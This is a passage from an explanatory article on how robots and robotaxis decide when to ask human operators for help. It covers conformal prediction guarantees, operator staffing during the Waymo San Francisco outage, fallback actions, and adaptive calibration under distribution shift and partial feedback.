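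A shared cause can also make each question harder to resolve. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If an assistant tells one car to go, it still can't move until the car in front does, so someone has to release them in the right order. Rushed operators may also make more mistakes, which would raise both error terms in the guarantee at once.

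A single answer can sometimes settle thousands of questions. Since the outage, Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer questions. This helps more than hiring a few extra assistants, because the number of questions no longer grows with the fleet.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each question took 30 seconds to answer, they could handle at most 2.8 questions per vehicle per hour. Outsiders can't tell whether that capacity is enough, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office contacted refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic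 failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

### What to do until the answer comes

At 15 metres per second, with an object 30 metres ahead, the example vehicle must start braking within half a second, after travelling 7.5 metres. Waymo's median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US. Sending the question and receiving the answer would take about 0.3 seconds, leaving the assistant about 0.2 seconds to look at the image, decide and reply. For assistants abroad, the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, which would leave no time to answer.

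The vehicle therefore has to start its fallback action before or when it sends its question to the operator. Slowing down at once gives the operator time to answer. A vehicle that keeps its speed travels 450 metres during a 30-second wait.

If no answer comes, the usual fallback for a self-driving car is to pull over. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to do this when they can't reach an assistant in time. Markey objects in his report that this assumes the vehicle can get to the side of the road without help. A car may have asked for help because it couldn't work out where it was safe to go.

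Stopping can also be dangerous. During the San Francisco outage, according to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

In the vehicle's loss table, stopping always has a loss of 6, but a realistic loss would depend on where the vehicle stops and for how long. The Austin car had already stopped at a safe distance from the bus, and waiting until the stop arms folded in would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. For a car stopped in the middle of an intersection, every minute adds to the loss.

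Suppose a car at a dark traffic light is 99% sure that it can go. Going when it shouldn't has a loss of 100, and each second of waiting has a loss of 0.05. A correct answer from an assistant can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the loss from waiting 20 seconds. The car should ask if it expects an answer within 20 seconds and otherwise go ahead carefully. In the invented blackout, where the wait is almost an hour, the loss from asking would be over 160.

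The car needs the queue length to apply this rule. Only the operations centre has that information, so it should send the expected wait to every vehicle. A car that has already waited 20 seconds should base its next decision on the remaining wait, because no decision can recover the first 20 seconds.

Other robots need different fallback actions. A drone that hovers while it waits uses up its battery, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. For each task, designers have to check the loss from waiting, and they should test the fallback with the connection switched off.

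### Limiting how often the robot asks

Conformal prediction limits how often the set misses the correct label, but not how often the robot asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can limit both.

Their robot tries to predict what a person wants, for example which bin an item belongs in.

1. A model gives each possible intention a confidence score, and the robot keeps those that reach a threshold.
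2. The robot plans the best action for each remaining intention.
3. If all of these actions are the same, the robot carries it out. If they differ, it asks the person what they want.

In one example, the robot keeps four intentions, "vegetables", "produce", "toys" and "orange", but the first two lead to the same bin, so there are only three actions. If only "vegetables" and "produce" remain, the robot doesn't need to ask. A vehicle with the set {dog, deer} doesn't need to ask either, because both labels lead to the same action.

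The designer chooses a limit for each risk, such as failure on at most 15% of tasks and requests for help on at most 30%. The method then tries many combinations of the threshold and the model's settings on calibration tasks. It keeps a combination only if it can reject, for every risk, the hypothesis that the risk is above its limit.

Suppose there are 400 calibration tasks and ten combinations. With a simple correction for testing ten combinations, each test needs a p-value below 0.005 to keep the overall chance of a wrong approval under 5%. One combination fails on 36 tasks and asks for help on 92, or 23%. If its true help rate were 30%, it would ask on 92 or fewer tasks only about 0.1% of the time. The result for failures is at least as clear, so the combination passes. Another combination asks on 110 tasks, or 27.5%. This is also under the 30% limit, but a combination with a true help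 rate of 30% would ask on 110 or fewer tasks about 15% of the time, so this one doesn't pass.

When no combination passes, the designer knows before deployment that the robot can't meet both limits, and has to improve the model, accept more failures or hire more people. Lidard and colleagues report that their method needed 5–30% less help than the methods they compared it with.

Their guarantee also assumes that people state their true intention when asked. However, limiting the help rate limits how much human mistakes can add to the failure rate. If failures are at most 15%, help requests are at most 30% and people answer wrongly 5% of the time, the total failure rate is at most 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 16.5%, compared with 18% at KnowNo's help rate.

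A company can derive the limit from its staffing. If eight operators can answer 960 questions an hour and 1,000 vehicles each meet 20 uncertain objects an hour, the vehicles can ask about at most 4.8% of those objects. The share should be well below that to avoid long queues. But the limit holds only on average, in conditions like those in the calibration data, so it offers no protection in a blackout.

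When operators can't answer every question, the operations centre has to choose which to answer first. It can rank the questions by the value of each answer divided by the time it takes. For the object on the road, "What is it?" was worth 2.54 and "Is it a pedestrian?" was worth 0.94. If the first takes 30 seconds to answer and the second takes 5, the second is worth more than twice as much per second. In an emergency, the centre could therefore switch its vehicles to narrow questions. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing in San Francisco that it had created a kind of triage system for operational issues.

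### Choosing whom to ask

Learned deferral is a way to choose between the classifier and one human, but a company with several operators also has to decide which one to ask. The most accurate operator isn't always the best choice, because some mistakes are worse than others.

Suppose an object is a bag with probability 0.95 and a pedestrian with probability 0.05. Operator A is cautious and calls 20% of bags "pedestrian" but only 2% of pedestrians "bag". Operator B calls 1% of bags "pedestrian" and 10% of pedestrians "bag". The vehicle keeps its speed if the operator answers "bag" and stops if the operator answers "pedestrian".

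| Operator | Wrong answers | Loss from missed pedestrians | Loss from stopping | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.5% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

Operator A is wrong 13 times as often as B, but the expected loss from asking A is less than half that from asking B. If the vehicle knew B's error rates, it would only slow down when B said "bag", which would reduce the expected loss to 2.7. That is still slightly worse than asking A. Without help, the vehicle's best action would be to stop, with a loss of 6.

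The labels in the set can also help select the operator. If one operator is good at telling dogs from deer and another at telling cyclists from motorcyclists, the vehicle can send {dog, deer} to the first. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a method that uses conformal sets to pick a group of experts for each input and combines their answers. In simulations with image labels from real people, this worked better than simpler ways of picking the group.

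For all of this, the company needs enough past answers from each operator to estimate their error rates for each pair of labels. To compare how often A and B miss pedestrians, it needs each operator's answers to perhaps a few hundred pictures of pedestrians, which it can collect with test questions. It also has to consider each operator's queue. If A has ten vehicles waiting and B has none, a vehicle that can't safely wait should ask B and slow down even if B answers "bag".

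## Whether the guarantee survives repeated decisions and changed conditions

Coverage of 95% applies to a single decision, but most tasks require many. If a vehicle classifies 20 objects on a trip and its misses are independent, the chance that all 20 sets contain the true label is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance can be as high as 95% if the misses occur on the same trips, for example because they all happen in fog. It can be as low as zero if the misses are spread evenly, because 20 sets with a 5% miss rate average one miss per trip.

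The simplest remedy is to divide α equally over the decisions. With α = 0.25% for each of the 20 sets, the chance that any of them misses is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the misses are related. This makes the sets larger, and the designers need at least 399 calibration examples before they can leave out any label. With exactly 399, one mislabelled photograph could put nearly every label in every set. Ren and colleagues criticize earlier work on robot motion as too conservative because it adds up risks in this way.

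Dividing α also assumes that every input resembles the calibration examples, and a robot's own actions can make this false. The food-sorting robot's language model takes the previous move into account when planning the next one, so if the robot has put an egg on the wrong plate, the model's next input describes a situation that a robot without errors would never reach. Similarly, a vehicle that mistakes an animal for a bag and doesn't slow down will take its next image from closer and at a higher speed than one that slowed down. Exchangeability then fails within a task, even if the tasks themselves are exchangeable.

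### Calibrating on whole tasks

For longer plans, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, as the robot in *Explore until Confident* does. It scores each calibration task by the lowest probability that the language model assigned to the correct option at any step. Each step in these tasks starts from a scene in which the robot has done all earlier steps correctly. The designers choose one cut-off from the scores, and the robot applies it at every step of a new task.

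If the correct options in a three-step task score 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task's score is the lowest of these, 0.35. Suppose nine calibration tasks score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.09. With α = 0.2, the cut-off is the eighth highest score, 0.22. In at least 80% of new tasks, on average, the correct option will then score 0.22 or more at every step.

The robot can't see a whole task in advance, so it builds its sets one step at a time. This gives the same result as building one set of complete plans, because the lowest score in a plan is at least 0.22 exactly when every score in that plan is.

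The rest of the proof shows why calibration tasks without errors are enough. If the first set contains the correct option, the robot either carries it out alone or gets it from the human, so the second step starts from a correct first step, as in the calibration data. The same holds for each later step until a set omits the correct option. After that, the robot may be in unfamiliar situations, but the task already counts as a failure, so later steps can't weaken the bound.

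In a multi-step task, the premises of the single-step guarantee have to hold at every step. If the gripper drops an item at step two, step three starts from a scene that the calibration data doesn't contain. The bound also doesn't limit the harm a robot does by continuing after a mistake. New tasks have to resemble the calibration tasks in length as well as content, because a longer task has more chances of a low score. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took Ren and colleagues about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

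Whole-task calibration gives noticeably smaller sets than dividing α evenly across the steps only when the hard steps are concentrated in a few tasks. If misses are independent, a 20-step task needs 99.74% coverage at each step to reach 95% overall, and dividing α gives 99.75%.

Requests for help also accumulate as a task gets longer. The food-sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps. If those requests were independent, it would ask at least once in 1 − 0.42³ = 93% of three-item trials, and it actually did so in 92%. At the same rate, it would ask about 12 times in a 20-item task.

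### Adjusting α after each miss

Even with whole-task calibration, the cut-off stays fixed after deployment. When a vehicle calibrated in summer drives into snow, its sets grow only if the classifier's probabilities spread out. A classifier that gives a snow-covered dog a 0.95 probability of being a bag will return {bag}, just as it would for a real bag in summer. Something like this probably happened with the traffic-sign videos, where the miss rate was more than three times the intended rate.

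Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the level in response to misses. The agent keeps a working level αₜ, builds each set at that level, finds out whether the set missed, and updates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is still the target, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a vehicle that meets snow at its second object might have this run:

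| Object | Working level | Does the set contain the true label? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | No | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | No | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | No | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Yes, because it contains every label | −0.025 |

As in Humbert and colleagues' method, a miss moves the level nine times as far as a success does. When the level is below zero, the set contains every label, so a miss is impossible.

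With a larger γ, the method reacts faster, but the sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. They tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate, with a 90% target and coverage measured over two-year windows. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well short with a fixed level but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive method. Gibbs and Candès examined twelve stocks and chose to show four, including Fannie Mae, because the fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method did well on all twelve.

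### What a long-run average allows

The guarantee makes no assumption about the data. After T decisions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181 ÷ T, which means nothing for the first 181 decisions. Most of that allowance is for having too few misses, though. The same proof gives a tighter limit on having too many, because the working level can never fall below −γ. At most 0.1T + 21 of the sets can miss, or 121 in the first 1,000.

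The first 23 sets could therefore all miss the true label without violating the guarantee, since it takes 23 misses in a row to push the level from 0.1 to below zero. In practice the sets would grow as the level fell, so the misses would probably stop sooner. But even one early miss could cause an accident if the object is a pedestrian, and good coverage over the next 10,000 objects wouldn't make up for it.

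*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. An agent could meet a 90% target on any data by repeatedly returning every label nine times and then an empty set once, but these sets would contain no information about the true label. Humbert and colleagues note that the chance of a miss at a particular moment can be far from the target rate α even when the data are independent and their distribution never changes.

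An easy period can also leave the agent badly prepared for a harder one. If summer driving is easier than the calibration data, the working level rises, say to 0.3, until the sets miss 10% of the time. When it snows, the sets would then have to miss 67 times in a row before the agent was guaranteed a full list.

Designers can protect the early decisions by choosing a stricter first level. With α₁ = 0.01, three misses are enough to return every label to the set, and the level takes 180 successes in a row to reach 0.1. Lidard and colleagues similarly argue that calibrating before deployment leaves fewer "unrecoverable" runs, in which a robot exceeds its permitted risk early on. They also point out that adaptive methods assume the robot always has a conservative fallback.

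### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the sets after any miss, including one that made no difference to the agent's action. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the sets and adjust a setting that controls how boldly the agent acts. One of their examples is a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, where the setting is the belt's speed:

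new speed = old speed + η × (target loss − actual loss).

The loss is the share of items the robot fails to grasp, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, a round without failures raises the speed from 0.500 to 0.505. If the robot then fails to grasp a quarter of the items in the next round, the speed falls to 0.485. In 1,000 simulated runs, this rule kept the average failure rate at or below 5% while the robot still moved many items. Two standard learning algorithms, one maximizing successful grasps and the other minimizing failures, both exceeded the limit.

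The guarantee requires a safe setting, meaning that if the agent stays at or below it for some number of steps K, its average loss over those steps doesn't exceed the target. The K steps give a vehicle time to brake or change course. A safe setting always exists for label sets, because a set of every label always includes the correct one. For actions, the designers have to know of a safe setting, and stopping isn't always safe, such as when a car stops in front of a fire engine.

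The average loss after t steps is then at most

target + (distance from the starting setting to the safe one ÷ η + K) ÷ t.

For a belt that starts at 0.5, is safe at a standstill and has K = 1, the limit is 11% after 100 rounds and 5.3% after 2,000.

Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy campus area, using pedestrians' paths from a drone video. Their controller raises the penalty for being near people when the robot gets too close, and aims for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. They compared it with a planner that stays out of prediction sets for the pedestrians' future positions and adjusts those sets by adaptive conformal inference. The table omits one step size for each method, which gave similar results.

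| Planner | Step size | Collision | Time to cross | Closest approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | – | Yes | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Avoids sets, fixed level | 0 | Yes | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | 5.2 m |
| Avoids sets, adaptive level | 0.1 | Yes | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Controller | 50 | Yes | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Controller | 100 | No | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
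| Controller | 1,000 | No | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Always cautious | – | No | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

Every planner met the 2-metre average target, including the one that ignored pedestrians and hit someone, so meeting the target does not show that a planner avoids collisions. The controller stayed safe at higher step sizes because it reacted quickly, and the designers had to test it to find out which step sizes were high enough.

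The set-based planner's sets often grew at the wrong time. A wrong prediction about a pedestrian far from the robot's path enlarged all the sets, sometimes until they left no free route. The robot then stood still, and pedestrians collided with it. Real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot, but the simulated ones followed recorded paths, so the simulation probably exaggerates that danger. The simulation also covered only one scene.

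### Learning only from the questions it asks

Both update rules require the outcome of each decision. A robot that asks a human when the set contains several labels, and acts alone when it contains only one, learns the true label only when it asks, and those cases are a biased sample.

With two classes, this bias hides every miss, because the vehicle asks only when its set contains both labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 600 get both labels and 400 get one, with 50 of the 400 wrong. A vehicle that learns only from the answers to its questions observes 600 successes and no misses, so adaptive conformal inference keeps raising its working level. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, 600 questions would move the level from 0.05 to 0.20. As the level rises, the sets shrink, and the vehicle asks less often and makes more mistakes on its own. The level never comes back down, because the vehicle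 doesn't observe those mistakes.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct for this by weighting each update. Their robot updates its threshold only when it sees a label, and it divides the update by the probability of seeing one. If the vehicle also had a random tenth of its singletons checked, it would find about 5 of the 50 mistakes and count each ten times. With the 600 questions counted once each, the estimate would be about 50 misses in 1,000, which matches the true rate.

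The method works only if the robot knows these probabilities and none of them is zero, so some sets with only one label must be checked too. A checker can label the images afterwards, so a vehicle doesn't have to wait for the answer. But rare checks make the updates erratic. When Zhao and colleagues revealed only 10% of the labels in a test on stock prices, large steps produced very wide intervals. Their proof also averages over which labels the robot sees, so an unlucky run can do worse. They acknowledge that real deployments are too short to rely on a long-run guarantee. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents another method that keeps long-run coverage when labels arrive only some of the time.

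### Whether the robot's uncertainty rose when it should have

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on robots that learn movements from a human expert. The robot predicts the expert's next movement, puts an interval around the prediction, and asks for a demonstration when the interval gets too wide. The intervals are ranges of positions rather than sets of labels, but they serve the same purpose.

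In simulation, a robot arm had learned to put a cup in one place, and then the expert began to prefer another. The intervals from Zhao and colleagues' method widened at once, and the share of time in which the expert stepped in rose from about 20% to 60%. That share stayed near 30% for a robot that measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among several trained models. At the change, this second robot's intervals missed all of the expert's movements, while those from Zhao and colleagues' method missed at most 40% and later settled at about 20%.

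Tests on a real robot arm gave similar results. The arm had learned to wipe a line off a whiteboard in a straight stroke, and the expert then switched to a zigzag. Partway through the task, the intervals became wide enough to trigger requests for help, which never happened with an expert who kept to straight strokes. After retraining on the new demonstrations, the arm's zigzag was more distinct than those learned with two of the other methods.

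Not every change produced this advantage. When the expert's preference moved in stages, the method asked for more help than the disagreement-based robot at only one of three stages. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert, the methods performed about equally. The designers also had the expert step in at random 20% of the time, so the probabilities in the formula were largely known. The chance of someone stepping in isn't known in this way when people do so because they happen to notice a problem.

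### Asking at random

A stricter version of the feedback problem arises when a robot either acts or asks, and never learns how its own actions turned out. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) solves it by having the agent ask questions at random. The method keeps a short list of possible thresholds and a running score for each. After a question, it raises the score of every threshold whose set would have contained the label, and raises it more for tighter thresholds. A question asked with a probability of 5% counts 20 times as much as it would if the agent asked every time. The agent then uses higher-scoring thresholds more often. Because chance alone decides when it asks, the sample isn't biased towards hard cases.

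The recommended share of decisions on which the agent asks a question falls as the run gets longer, from 10% for 1,000 decisions to 1% for a million. The guarantee is also weaker on shorter runs. With six possible thresholds and a setting of 95%, expected coverage is at least 78% after 10,000 decisions and at least 91% after a million, counting every question as a miss.

Skalse and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on distorted ones, or on handwriting from another source. Coverage stayed above both the guaranteed minimum and the classifier's accuracy. It was often higher than the target, so the sets were larger than necessary. A version that adjusted its setting during the run came closer to the target.

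The proof assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, so the agent's actions can't affect it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) proves long-run coverage without that assumption. The agent sees the true label only when that label is in its set, as when a person picks from a list or answers "none of these". But after every decision, including those it makes without asking a person, the agent has to learn whether the set contained the true label.

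Neither result covers the vehicle on the road, because its actions affect the data it collects. Braking for an animal changes what the camera records next, and if the vehicle drives past a supposed bag, it may never receive the object's true label.
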